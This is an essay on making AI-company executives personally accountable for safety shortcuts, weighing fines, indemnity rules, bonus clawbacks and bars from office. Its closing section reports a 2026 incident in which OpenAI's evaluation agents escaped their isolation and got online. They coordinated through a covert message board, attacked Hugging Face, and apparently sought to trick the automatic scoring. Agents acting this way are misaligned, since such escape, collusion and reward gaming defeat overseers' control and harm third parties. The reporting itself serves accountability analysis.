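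Even the FCA finds it difficult to say what reasonable steps are when AI acts on its own. Its executive director Sheldon Mills led its study of AI in consumer finance, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). According to Simmons & Simmons, nobody who responded to the study wanted to change the accountability model, and the review described the regime as a safeguard against companies that pursue growth at all costs and treat penalties as a price. But it also found that the regime is weaker where AI works within set limits and people only monitor it, because a manager may be clearly accountable for such a system and still struggle to show meaningful control over it. The review called for more guidance from the FCA.

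AI developers face a more severe version of this problem, because they use their newest models internally before anyone else understands them. The manager responsible for internal deployment could not read everything that thousands of agents did. A reasonable standard would probably focus on decisions made beforehand, such as which systems the agents could access and who could stop them.

Supervision may be the hardest part of the regime to copy. Officials supervise large banks all year round, reading board papers, questioning senior managers and demanding changes long before anyone considers a fine. American regulators have traditionally kept examiners inside the biggest banks. A British supervisor who sees that a bank is about to move five million customers to a new system can ask for the test results in advance, although this did not prevent the failure of TSB's migration. At an AI developer,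 an official with similar access could ask for the missing test while there were still three weeks to run it. The named manager would know that, without such an official, the regulator might learn of the shortcut only from a whistleblower or an accident.

The British government has shown that it can extend the regime to a young industry. Simmons & Simmons report that the regime will apply almost in full to authorised cryptocurrency firms, and that the FCA dismissed the firms' argument that their global business made them a special case. But these firms need the FCA's permission to operate in Britain, so the FCA can refuse it if they won't name their managers. An AI law would have to require a similar permission before it could make approval of managers a condition of getting it.

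## Fines and pay clawbacks for executives, and who ends up paying them

When the FCA fined Jes Staley £1.1 million, its rules barred Barclays from paying the fine for him. In the United States, an AI developer could often pay its chief executive's fine under an indemnity, a promise to cover an executive's legal costs or penalties. Its investors would then bear the cost, as they would if the company itself were fined. If the company paid a $5 million fine for a chief executive who owned 1.4% of its shares, the executive would bear $70,000 of it.

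### What the company can pay

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations. The Delaware Code's *§ 145. Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, judgments, settlements and fines, subject to conditions.

Suppose a court imposes a $5 million fine on the chief executive who cancelled the test. The company can pay the executive's defence lawyers during the case, provided the executive promises to repay the money if it turns out they weren't entitled to it. After the verdict, the directors who are not defendants decide whether the company may also pay the fine, or leave that decision to an outside lawyer or the shareholders.

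To approve the payment, the directors must find that the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the decision was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. This standard doesn't include the public's interests, so an early release worth $40 million could meet it. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. The directors would struggle to justify paying if the head of safety had written in the email that the law required the test, but they might well pay if the head of safety had written only that it was important. They could still approve payment after a conviction, because under the Delaware Code a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith.

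At a founder-controlled company, the directors who decide whether to reimburse an executive may owe their seats to that person. They may also have little choice. The law firm Potter Anderson notes in *Indemnification and Advancement Provisions* that many large corporations have gone beyond the statute to protect their directors and officers from the risk of being sued.

### What insurers can pay

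Delaware is stricter about lawsuits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. A company would gain nothing by winning money from its directors and then handing it back, so it can generally cover only their legal costs. But it can buy insurance even against liabilities it couldn't cover itself. This is how insurance could pay the Meta directors' $190 million settlement. Insurers also paid most of Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with its former executives.

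Directors' and officers' insurance usually comes in several parts. One pays the executive directly when the company can't, for example because it is bankrupt. Another, called Side B, repays the company for what it has spent indemnifying executives. i-law's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Directors Liability* describes Side B as "a form of balance sheet protection". Policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only once a court has made a final finding of it. Under those policies, executives have a good reason to settle before judgment, because doing so keeps their cover.

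### When the executive really pays

Since 2004, Britain has barred firms from insuring against financial regulators' fines, because insurance "undermines their impact as an incentive to good conduct", as the regulator's chief lawyer put it in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Bans Insurance Cover For Regulatory Fines* (2003). The current rule, in the FCA's *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties*, also forbids a firm to pay an FCA fine imposed on a present or former employee, but it allows insurance for the cost of fighting the case.

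Outside finance, the *Companies Act 2006* stops British companies from indemnifying a director against a criminal fine or a regulator's penalty. Companies can still cover damages that a director owes to outsiders.

American regulators can get a similar result through settlements. In the standard settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the defendant promises not to accept reimbursement for a penalty from the company, an insurer or anybody else. A new AI regulator would have to insist on this promise in each settlement, unless the law already banned reimbursement.

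| What the executive owes | Can the company pay? | Can insurance pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyers | Usually | Yes |
| A fine, at a Delaware company | Yes, if the executive acted in good faith | Sometimes, though many policies exclude fines |
| A settlement with shareholders suing for a Delaware company | No | Yes |
| An SEC penalty settled on standard terms | No | No |
| An FCA fine | No | No |

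An executive can expect to pay a fine personally when a rule or settlement forbids reimbursement, or when the directors find bad faith and no insurer covers it. Even then, a sympathetic board can offset it with a bigger bonus the following year. Legal fees in a complicated case can also easily exceed a fine like Carlos Abarca's £81,620, and the company may pay those fees.

### Why a fixed fine barely touches a billionaire

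In 2018, Elon Musk agreed to pay the SEC $20 million over tweets about taking Tesla private. That was about 0.1% of his fortune of roughly $20 billion. A few weeks later, he replied "Worth it" when someone on Twitter brought up the cost.

A small fine relative to someone's fortune can still deter them if it exceeds what they gain. The trouble is that a founder's gain from a shortcut grows with their stake, while a fixed fine stays the same. If money is all that matters to the executive, the fine has to exceed

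ownership share × company's gain ÷ probability of the fine

Suppose a company gains $40 million by skipping a test, and the people responsible each face a 10% chance of a personal fine. A manager who owns 0.01% of the shares gains $4,000, so any fine above $40,000 is enough to deter them. The chief executive, who owns 1.4%, gains $560,000, so the fine has to exceed $5.6 million. A law that caps personal fines at $1 million would therefore deter the manager but not the chief executive, who made the decision to skip the test.

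Wealth makes this worse because rich people will pay more for what they want. If being first is worth $10 million to the chief executive, as in the earlier example, the fine has to exceed about $105 million.

One solution is to scale the fine to income. Finland does this for ordinary offences by setting a number of days based on how serious the offence is, then multiplying it by an amount based on the offender's daily income. In 2023 the businessman Anders Wiklöf had to pay €121,000 for driving at 82 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The FCA also ties fines to income, with a starting point of up to 40% of what a manager earned from the job.

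Income is a poor measure of a founder's wealth, though. Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, so a fine of 40% of his salary would be 40 cents. The FCA also counts benefits and can raise a fine for deterrence, but in his case it would rely almost entirely on those adjustments.

Scaling the fine to wealth would fix this. The $105 million needed in the example is less than 0.4% of a $28 billion fortune. But wealth is harder to measure than income, particularly if it is in shares with no market price, and some of it may be held in trusts. An American defendant would also argue that the fine violated the constitutional ban on excessive fines, because courts compare a fine with the gravity of the offence, which doesn't depend on the offender's wealth.

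The fine should probably scale with the executive's stake in the developer rather than with their total wealth. An executive with a larger stake gains more from the shortcut, which is a reason to fine them more besides their ability to pay. A chief executive who owns no shares would need a different measure, such as total pay.

### China's fine on Didi and its leaders

Chinese regulators can fine a company and the people who run it in the same decision. On 21 July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking cybersecurity and data laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan (about $148,000) each, about 1/8,000 of the company's fine.

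*Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022) translates the regulator's explanation, which lists 16 violations over seven years, including the collection of 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers. The regulator held the company responsible because its headquarters set policy for every line of business and supervised data protection through its own committees. The regulator said only that the two executives "had management responsibility for the illegal activities", and published no finding that either had ordered the violations or known about them.

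This standard is much easier to meet than the ones that have frustrated American prosecutors. Under it, a regulator could fine the chief executive for the skipped test even if a manager two levels down had quietly dropped it. The case was also unusual because Didi had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay its New York listing, and the regulator accused it of national security violations but refused to describe them. Executives elsewhere would expect a chance to contest such accusations in open court.

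The ratio of 8,026 to 1 is mostly a result of the maximum penalties set by law. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the 5% maximum under China's Personal Information Protection Law. The same law limits an individual's fine to 1 million yuan, however large the company is, and both executives received that maximum.

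At Didi's ratio of personal to company fines, a $2 billion fine on Anthropic would come with a fine of about $250,000 on its chief executive, who would already have lost about $29 million through his shares. Any effect of the personal fine would probably come from the embarrassment of being named. The Chinese regulator seems to value publicity, as it promised to expose typical cases more and to make each one a warning to others.

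China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a much lower ratio. For the most serious security failures, such as those that knock out the main functions of critical infrastructure, the operator is fined 2 million to 10 million yuan, and the managers and other staff directly responsible are fined 200,000 to 1 million yuan each, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The maximum fine for the company is only ten times the maximum for a person.

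The ratio is low because the maximum fine for companies is low. It is ten million yuan, or about $1.4 million, which is not much more than California's limit under SB 53. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that this is still ten times the previous maximum for critical infrastructure. The personal fines can also apply to ordinary staff. An engineer earning 500,000 yuan a year could be fined 1 million yuan, or two years' pay, an amount that would hardly affect a billionaire founder.

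The law punishes poor network security but doesn't require AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The rule closest to a ban on safety shortcuts forbids companies from leaving known security flaws in a product unrepaired or failing to tell users about them. If a company refuses an order to fix the problem, or if harm follows, the managers directly responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or more if the consequences are severe.

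### Holding back bankers' bonuses

Withholding money from an executive is easier than collecting a fine, so British banks have to defer part of a senior employee's bonus for years. If a bank discovers a problem in the meantime, it can reduce the unpaid part, a reduction known as malus. It needs a clawback only for money it has already paid.

The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) relaxed these rules in October. Some senior managers previously had to wait at least seven years for the last of their bonus, and now the minimum is four years. The bank must hold back 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. From a £1 million bonus, it holds back £468,000 and can release a quarter of that each year. If the bank discovered after two years that a safety check had been skipped, it could still cancel the remaining £234,000.

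The PRA justified the four-year period with its own analysis, which found that 70% of bad outcomes in recent years emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three. Banks would have to rely on clawback for the remaining 30%. Rules from 2015 allowed banks to recover bonuses for seven years, with up to three more for senior managers, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Authorities Issue Remuneration Rules*.

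The grounds on which banks can cut bonuses would suit the skipped-test case. The PRA tells banks that they can act on a serious failure of risk management even if it caused no loss, so under the same rule an AI firm wouldn't have to wait for its model to do damage. The PRA also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people who should have known about a failure and did nothing, and of senior staff who set the firm's culture and strategy. A chief executive who only insisted that the release date couldn't slip could lose money on that basis. Banks should also freeze bonuses during an investigation, which removes the incentive to drag it out until the money is paid.

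Each bank applies the policy to its own staff. The PRA refused to set a threshold for cutting pay because it wanted to leave that decision to firms. This discretion is reasonable where a supervisor reads the bank's pay records, but an AI developer's board could use it to do nothing.

### American clawbacks

The American rule for listed companies leaves boards very little discretion, but it has a narrow trigger. Under the SEC's *Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a company that has to correct its published accounts must recover any bonus its executives received over the previous three years because of the wrong figures, and it can be delisted if it doesn't. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards* points out that this applies even if no one did anything wrong. The company also may not indemnify the executives for what they lose.

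The clawback rule applies only when a company has to correct its accounts, and skipping a safety test doesn't make revenue figures wrong. Anthropic has had to follow the rule since its shares began trading, but it would not have to recover any pay if its chief executive cancelled a test, even if the model then caused a disaster. The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it would not apply to a bonus for meeting a release date. Congress could add a second trigger, such as a regulator's finding that the company had concealed or skipped a required test. It would then have to decide how much the executive should repay, because there would be no corrected accounts from which to calculate the excess.

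The US Justice Department has tried to persuade companies to claw back pay voluntarily. Under a three-year pilot programme that began in March 2023, a company settling a criminal case could deduct from its fine any pay it withheld or recovered from the employees at fault, or from supervisors who knew about the misconduct or deliberately ignored it. A company that faced a $100 million fine and withheld a $5 million bonus would pay $95 million and keep the $5 million. If a company tried in good faith to recover pay and failed, it could still deduct up to a quarter of the amount it sought.

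Few companies used the offer. Halfway through the pilot, the Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note* counted 16 companies that had agreed to link pay to compliance, as every settlement now required. Only three had received reduced fines: the chemicals company Albemarle, the software company SAP and TD Bank. All three had withheld bonuses, and none had recovered money already paid. Companies told the department that recovery was slow and could cost more in legal fees than it brought in.

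The sums were also small. Albemarle withheld about $763,000 and paid a criminal penalty of about $98 million, so shareholders bore more than 99% of the total. The department called its programme a success, mainly because companies were changing their bonus criteria, but it offered little evidence that the changes had prevented crimes.

The pilot's three years ended in March 2026. That month the Department of Justice adopted a single policy under which companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges entirely, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). In June the department's *Corporate Enforcement* page still described the pilot but didn't mention a renewal. Even if the pilot continues, deducting withheld pay from a fine is of no use to a company that expects no fine.

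### Founders paid in shares

These schemes only work if the company owes the executive money or has recently paid them some. A founder typically gets shares when the company is worth almost nothing and owns them outright a few years later. By the time the company can train a frontier model, the board has no bonus to cancel and no claim on the shares. Sam Altman was out of reach for a different reason, since he said in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

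Hired staff are easier to punish this way because they may have several years of share awards still to come, as an AI researcher might, and the company can cancel those without going to court. In the version of the case where a manager two levels down drops the test, the manager could lose a fortune while the founder who demanded speed loses nothing.

Shares in a private company are also hard to value and sell, which would complicate a fine but gives the company an unusual sanction. Shareholders in a private developer often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, as OpenAI was doing for its employees in late 2023. The company could exclude an executive from the next sale while it investigated a skipped test, though this wouldn't matter much to a founder who is already rich or can borrow against the shares.

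Start-up investors already use a stronger tool. They often require founders to let the company buy back some of their shares cheaply if they leave within about four years. A law could require a similar arrangement for safety. The chief executive with a $28 billion stake might have to place 1% of it, or $280 million, in an account controlled by an outsider, while keeping almost all their votes. The executive would forfeit those shares if a regulator proved that they had skipped a required test. At a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss would be $28 million, well above the $10.6 million that the shortcut is worth to them in the example.

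Holding back shares, unlike holding back cash, can also reward an executive for taking a shortcut. If an early release raises the share price, the shares in the account gain value too, and the executive benefits unless someone discovers the shortcut. The PRA likes deferred shares because their value follows the bank's performance, but a developer can perform very well for years by skipping tests that nobody checks.

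## Banning executives from office

An executive who forfeits $280 million of shares can go back to work the next day and approve another early release. A bar takes away the job instead. British regulators can ban people from working in finance, and several other systems reach executives in other industries:

| Bar | Trigger | Who decides | Length | What the person may not do | Penalty for breach |
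|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK director disqualification | Unfit conduct, usually at an insolvent company, or certain crimes | A court, unless the person agrees to the ban | Up to 15 years | Form, promote or manage any company | Up to 2 years in prison |
| UK competition disqualification | The company broke competition law and the director is unfit | As above | Up to 15 years | As above | As above |
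| US SEC bar | Securities fraud and unfitness | Usually a federal court, at the SEC's request | Any period, or for life | Be an officer or director of a public company | Contempt of court |
| US drug debarment | Usually a conviction connected with drug regulation | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Permanent after a federal drug felony, otherwise up to 5 years | Work in any capacity for a company with an approved or pending drug application | Up to $250,000 per violation |
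| EU NIS2 ban | The company missed a deadline to fix security faults | A court or other national body, at the regulator's request | Until the company complies | Manage that company | Set by each country |

### What it takes to bar someone

Nobody needs a licence to become a company director in Britain, but a court can disqualify a person from being one. A disqualified person may not take part in managing a company "whether directly or indirectly" without the court's permission, according to the official notes on Section 204 of the Enterprise Act 2002. The Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 sets the prison term for breach.

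British authorities use this power often. Mather's *What the latest Insolvency Service enforcement statistics show us* reports 1,158 disqualifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,037 the year before, with an average length of 8.1 years. But very few resemble the case of an AI executive. Of the 1,153 disqualifications in a slightly earlier count by the Insolvency Service (2026), 1,044 concerned insolvent or dissolved companies, and 773 of those involved abuse of Covid support schemes. These figures show that courts and officials can process many bans, but not that bans deter the heads of large companies.

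The competition version suits AI better because the company doesn't have to fail first. The Competition and Markets Authority must show that the company broke competition law and that the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. Directors who didn't join a cartel can still be banned if they ought to have known about it. A director can also accept a ban by giving a binding undertaking, as the authority explained in Companies House's *Director disqualification and competition law* (2019). Edwin Coe's *Director Disqualification* reports that officials rarely used the power before 2019 and cites a seven-year ban for price-fixing in 2020. If Parliament wrote a similar rule for breaches of a duty to test AI models, a court could ban a chief executive who skipped the test, and possibly one who only insisted on the release date.

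The SEC's bars are for people who deceive investors. It obtained 119 bars in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A chief executive wouldn't be barred for skipping a safety test, but might be for telling investors that the test had taken place.

Even then, the SEC would have to prove intent or something close to it. In 2022 it accused Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, of misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle. But the charges were for negligence, for which the SEC can't obtain a bar, as Rosenfeld points out in *Elon Musk and the Virtues of Restraint* (2024).

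Drug debarment covers the widest range of jobs. The statute, govinfo's *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, would bar a research chief with a felony conviction over a drug approval from returning to the industry, even as an accountant. In March 2025 the FDA permanently debarred Bernardo Garmendia, who had been convicted of conspiracy to commit wire fraud over a clinical trial, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Bans Drug Felon Bernardo Garmendia for Life from Industry*. A permanently debarred person can get the ban cut to as little as one year by giving investigators substantial help.

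The FDA can also debar a senior manager who has not been convicted, if the manager knew about a colleague's felony, knew it was illegal, and failed to report it or take other suitable action. A manager who deliberately avoids learning what the colleague did is treated as having known. A similar rule for AI would give executives less reason to cancel a test for fear of an awkward result, although the drug rule applies only after a court has convicted the colleague.

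NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, uses bans on executives to make companies comply. A regulator first orders a company to fix its faults. If that fails, the regulator sets a deadline, and if the company misses it, the regulator can ask for a temporary ban on the chief executive or legal representative (EUR-Lex). The ban applies to companies the directive calls "essential", not to the less critical ones it calls "important" (DLA Piper, 2025).

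An executive can avoid a NIS2 ban by complying late. A similar rule for AI would deter a developer from refusing to run a test, but not from quietly skipping one. If a regulator discovered this after the release and ordered the test, the chief executive could keep the job by running it then.

### Losing the job, and staying out of it

Insurance can pay an executive's settlement but can't restore their job after a ban. In the skipped-test case, early release is worth about $10.6 million to the chief executive, including the satisfaction of being first. A 10% chance of a ban outweighs that gain if the executive would pay more than about $106 million to keep running the company. That seems likely for someone who has $28 billion and still goes to work every day. The threat is weaker for an executive who is about to retire or expects a generous severance payment.

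Removing an executive can work even if the threat of removal didn't deter them, but only if that executive, rather than the company as a whole, was the reason for the shortcuts. The length of the ban also matters. A NIS2 ban, for example, would end once the company had fixed its faults, and the executive could then return and take different shortcuts.

### Elon Musk keeps his job

On 7 August 2018 Musk, then Tesla's chairman and chief executive, told his 22 million Twitter followers that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". He had met representatives of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but nobody had made a firm commitment or discussed that price. Tesla's shares rose more than 6%.

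The SEC reportedly offered to settle for a $10 million fine and two years without Musk as chairman. Musk blocked the deal and told Tesla's board he would step down if it went ahead, according to *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe* (Laursen, 2018). On 27 September the SEC sued him and asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Tesla's shares fell 13.9% the next day, wiping out about $7 billion in market value.

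Musk owned about 22% of Tesla, according to *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements with Elon Musk and Tesla* by Clayton (2018), then the SEC's chairman. The fall therefore cost Musk about $1.5 billion on paper, more than 75 times the fine he later paid, and cost the other shareholders about $5.5 billion. A personal sanction is supposed to spare investors, but if they think a founder is irreplaceable, the threat of a bar can cost them more than a very large corporate fine.

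Two days after suing, the SEC announced a settlement, in which neither Musk nor Tesla admitted or denied the allegations:

- Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, which went to harmed investors.
- Musk gave up the chair to an independent director and could not return to it for three years.
- Tesla added two independent directors and set up a committee to oversee Musk's public statements.
- Musk needed approval from Tesla's lawyers before tweeting anything that might matter to investors.

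He remained a director and chief executive. Tesla's shares jumped 17%.

Less than six months later, Musk tweeted a production forecast without approval. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt, but backed down after the judge seemed sceptical. Musk tried to get out of the agreement and lost in court in 2022 and 2023. But in February 2023, a jury took less than two hours to clear him in a $12 billion shareholder suit over the original tweets.

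In January 2025 the SEC sued Musk again, for disclosing too late that he had bought a large stake in Twitter in 2022, and put investors' losses at $150 million. A judge approved a $1.5 million settlement in July 2026 despite "red flags" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*). This was the largest penalty the SEC had ever obtained for late disclosure alone, but a trust in Musk's name owed the money, and he avoided a personal judgment.

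The 2018 settlement removed Musk as Tesla's chairman but let him stay on as chief executive, and it didn't visibly make him more careful with securities law. Even the full bar that the SEC first wanted might not have prevented the Twitter offence, because Musk committed it as an investor, and someone barred from being a director can still buy shares.

### Ways around a bar

Suppose a court bars the chief executive who skipped the test for five years. None of the existing systems would close every route back to influence:

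| Route | UK disqualification | SEC bar | US drug debarment | NIS2 ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the company | Illegal if they help to manage it | Legal unless they do an officer's job in practice | Illegal | Legal unless they manage it in practice |
| Vote as a shareholder | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Start another company | Illegal | Legal if the company is private | Illegal once it applies for drug approval | Legal |
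| Work abroad | Mostly legal | Legal if the company isn't public in the US | Illegal if the company has a US application | Legal |

The SEC barred the shoe designer Steve Madden from office for seven years after his conviction for securities fraud. Rosenfeld recounts that Madden stayed on as his company's creative and design chief for $700,000 a year, even while in prison. This was a reasonable compromise, since designing shoes gave him little opportunity to deceive investors. A similar arrangement at an AI developer would be dangerous, because a barred founder who became "chief scientist" could still decide how to train the next model and which tests to leave out.

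To catch hidden control, British law counts a person as a "shadow director" if the directors usually follow that person's instructions. This is difficult to prove if a founder gives instructions by phone. A founder with most of the votes may not need to give any, because the directors know the founder can replace them.

A famous founder could easily start a new company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff within days. A British disqualification would at least stop a founder from setting up another British company, while an SEC bar would leave them free to run a private company.

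Drug debarment is the best model for dealing with a barred executive who moves abroad. A foreign company that wants to sell a drug in the United States needs American approval, so it can't employ a debarred person either. An AI law could similarly forbid any developer that sells frontier models in a country to use the services of someone barred there. The law would not constrain a developer willing to give up that market.

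### What an order should cover, and who could issue it

To close these routes, an order would have to take away the founder's power over AI models as well as their title:

- **Training and release.** The founder could take no part, in any capacity or at any company, in decisions to train, use internally or release a model above a set size. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is one possible limit.
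- **Share votes.** An independent trustee would vote the founder's shares until the bar ended. The founder would keep the shares and any profit on them, but couldn't dismiss the trustee.
- **Computing.** The founder could not buy, rent or direct enough computing power to train such a model. Cloud companies would check large customers against a public list and pay a penalty for knowingly supplying a barred person.

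A drug company that knowingly uses a debarred person risks a $1 million penalty per violation, according to the version of the statute published by the US Government Publishing Office. A ban on AI executives would need a much larger penalty for companies, because a large cloud company might treat $1 million as a routine expense.

A licensing authority could refuse to approve a founder, but a court can bar someone from an industry even where no such authority exists. In January 2022 a federal judge banned Martin Shkreli from the pharmaceutical industry for life, after the Federal Trade Commission and seven states sued over a scheme to keep cheaper versions of his company's drug Daraprim off the market. The judge found that Shkreli had continued to control the company while in prison for securities fraud, partly by using a smuggled phone, so her order also covers indirect participation in the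 industry.

If an executive of a listed AI developer, such as Alphabet or (since its November 2026 share sale) Anthropic, defrauded investors, the SEC could already ask a court to bar them from office. Other agencies could negotiate a voluntary bar in a settlement. California could amend SB 53 to let its attorney general seek a bar as well as a fine, and Britain could add AI safety to the grounds for disqualification. EU legislators would probably have to amend the AI Act, because developing an AI model does not alone bring a company under NIS2.

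Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Congress could also give a new regulator of this kind the power to bar executives from office, with an appeal to the courts.

### Who gets hurt when a founder goes

Rosenfeld, who used to help run enforcement at the SEC's New York office, thinks the agency should not have sought a full bar against Musk. He argues that its job is to protect investors, and that Tesla's investors needed Musk. Clayton made a milder version of this point when he announced the settlement, saying that the skills of certain individuals may matter to a company's future.

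This argument is much weaker for a safety regulator. If a developer slows down without its founder, shareholders lose money, but people outside the company may be safer. The public has more to lose if the founder understands the model's dangers better than anyone else. A court could deal with that by letting the founder brief a successor or do supervised safety research.

But the argument may still succeed in practice, because the more valuable a founder seems, the more reluctant a regulator will be to remove them. The SEC dropped its demand for a full bar within two days, after the share price had fallen sharply. An AI founder whose company had government contracts and a $2 trillion valuation would be in an even stronger position, so the chance of a bar might be well below 10%.

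Governments could also use bars for political purposes. A president who disliked a founder's views could have an agency threaten the founder with a bar, and even the threat can do damage. Musk said he settled because Tesla's lenders would otherwise have cut off its funding. To limit this risk, a law could list the grounds for a bar and leave the decision to a court. NIS2, for example, requires a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. These rules would only help a founder whose company had enough money to last until the verdict.

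Courts offer less protection against favouritism. The judge in the Twitter case had serious doubts about the settlement but found that the law gave her little room to reject it, according to Raw Story's *Wary judge greenlights dubious Musk-SEC deal despite 'significant misgivings'* (2026). She wrote that its fairness was for citizens "to decide at the ballot box" (quoted in Washenko, *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment*, 2026).

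An agency's willingness to enforce can also change quickly. The SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years, according to the law firm Sidley. The consultancy Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted only 92 new actions in the following six months. If state attorneys general could also seek bars against AI executives, a lenient federal agency would matter less, but more officials could threaten a founder for political reasons.

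Finally, the successor might be worse. A board could replace a founder who skipped a test with a manager who cares only about revenue, and a founder who kept their votes could install a loyal deputy. The Tesla settlement suggests a partial remedy, because it added independent directors as well as removing the chairman. A court that barred an AI chief executive could likewise require new directors and forbid the company to offer the model until it had run the missing test. The successor would then have to run the test regardless of their own views, and would know why the last chief executive was barred.

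## Proving that one person is to blame for a decision made by many

A prosecutor who wants to imprison an executive, or a regulator who wants to bar one, usually has to prove what that executive did wrong. This is fairly easy in the skipped-test case, because one person made the decision after reading a warning. In large companies, however, several people often each contribute part of a decision, nobody knows everything, and some steps happen automatically. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials.

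Suppose the test is skipped even though nobody cancels it. A researcher knows that an earlier model tried to escape its test environment, and a security engineer knows that the new environment has a weak spot. A product manager who has heard about neither shortens the schedule. The release software then publishes the model automatically because nobody marked the test as compulsory. Anyone who knew all this would have stopped the release, but each of the three can truthfully say they didn't know enough to stop it, and no person published the model.

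Judges can sometimes combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. A US appeals court did this in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Judges can't do this with an individual, because if a crime requires a guilty mind, the person on trial must have had it. What the researcher and the engineer knew therefore doesn't count against the product manager.

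AI agents make it harder to blame one person, because the agent that does the damage can't be guilty of anything. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that their makers can neither predict nor control. Matthias thought society would have to either ban such machines or accept that nobody was responsible for what they did. Criminal law has long treated an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief. An executive who ordered an AI agent to hack a rival could be guilty on the same principle, but the principle doesn't help when no human wanted the hacking to happen.

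### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but some found a way to leave each other messages and got online.

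About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later.

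There had been warnings since May. OpenAI described them in a technical report on 26 August and summarised them in a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table lists the main decisions and what a prosecutor would still have to find out about each.

| When | What people did | What they knew or could have known | What a prosecutor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Switched off some safeguards and let a very persistent model work for a long time | The test's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible | Who approved this, and whether anyone had asked for stronger barriers |
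| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The barriers had failed | Whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop | Agents were using a message board and trying to move through the internal network | Who accepted the advice, and why |
| 5–6 July | Responders found a serious break-in to an internal system, took it offline and rebuilt it | Their leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance | Whether anyone had told the leaders about May and June |
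| 7 July | Staff restarted the tests | Responders had found the break-in two days earlier | Who approved the restart, and what that person had heard |

On-call staff knew the most in June, but they probably had little say over the research programme. The leaders of the July response had more authority but, according to OpenAI, didn't know the most important fact. A prosecutor would have a promising case against someone who had known about all three warnings and restarted the tests anyway, but no such person appears in OpenAI's account.

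OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also plans to "clarify decision rights" for similar incidents, including who may pause or end an experiment. A defence lawyer could cite that plan to argue that staff weren't sure who could stop the tests, which would make it harder to blame any one of them for not doing so.

METR's investigation was about the agents, so it doesn't fill the gap. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine, and the company's own investigation process was outside their remit. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The public has therefore learned far more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why people let the tests continue. Forlini points out that OpenAI also didn't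 publish the instructions it gave the agents.

State attorneys general have started looking for the missing evidence. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, told the company to preserve any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards, along with material on the staff who knew about them. Alabama then subpoenaed OpenAI. The title of the Alabama Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names the chief executive as well as the company, but opening an investigation takes much less evidence than bringing a charge.

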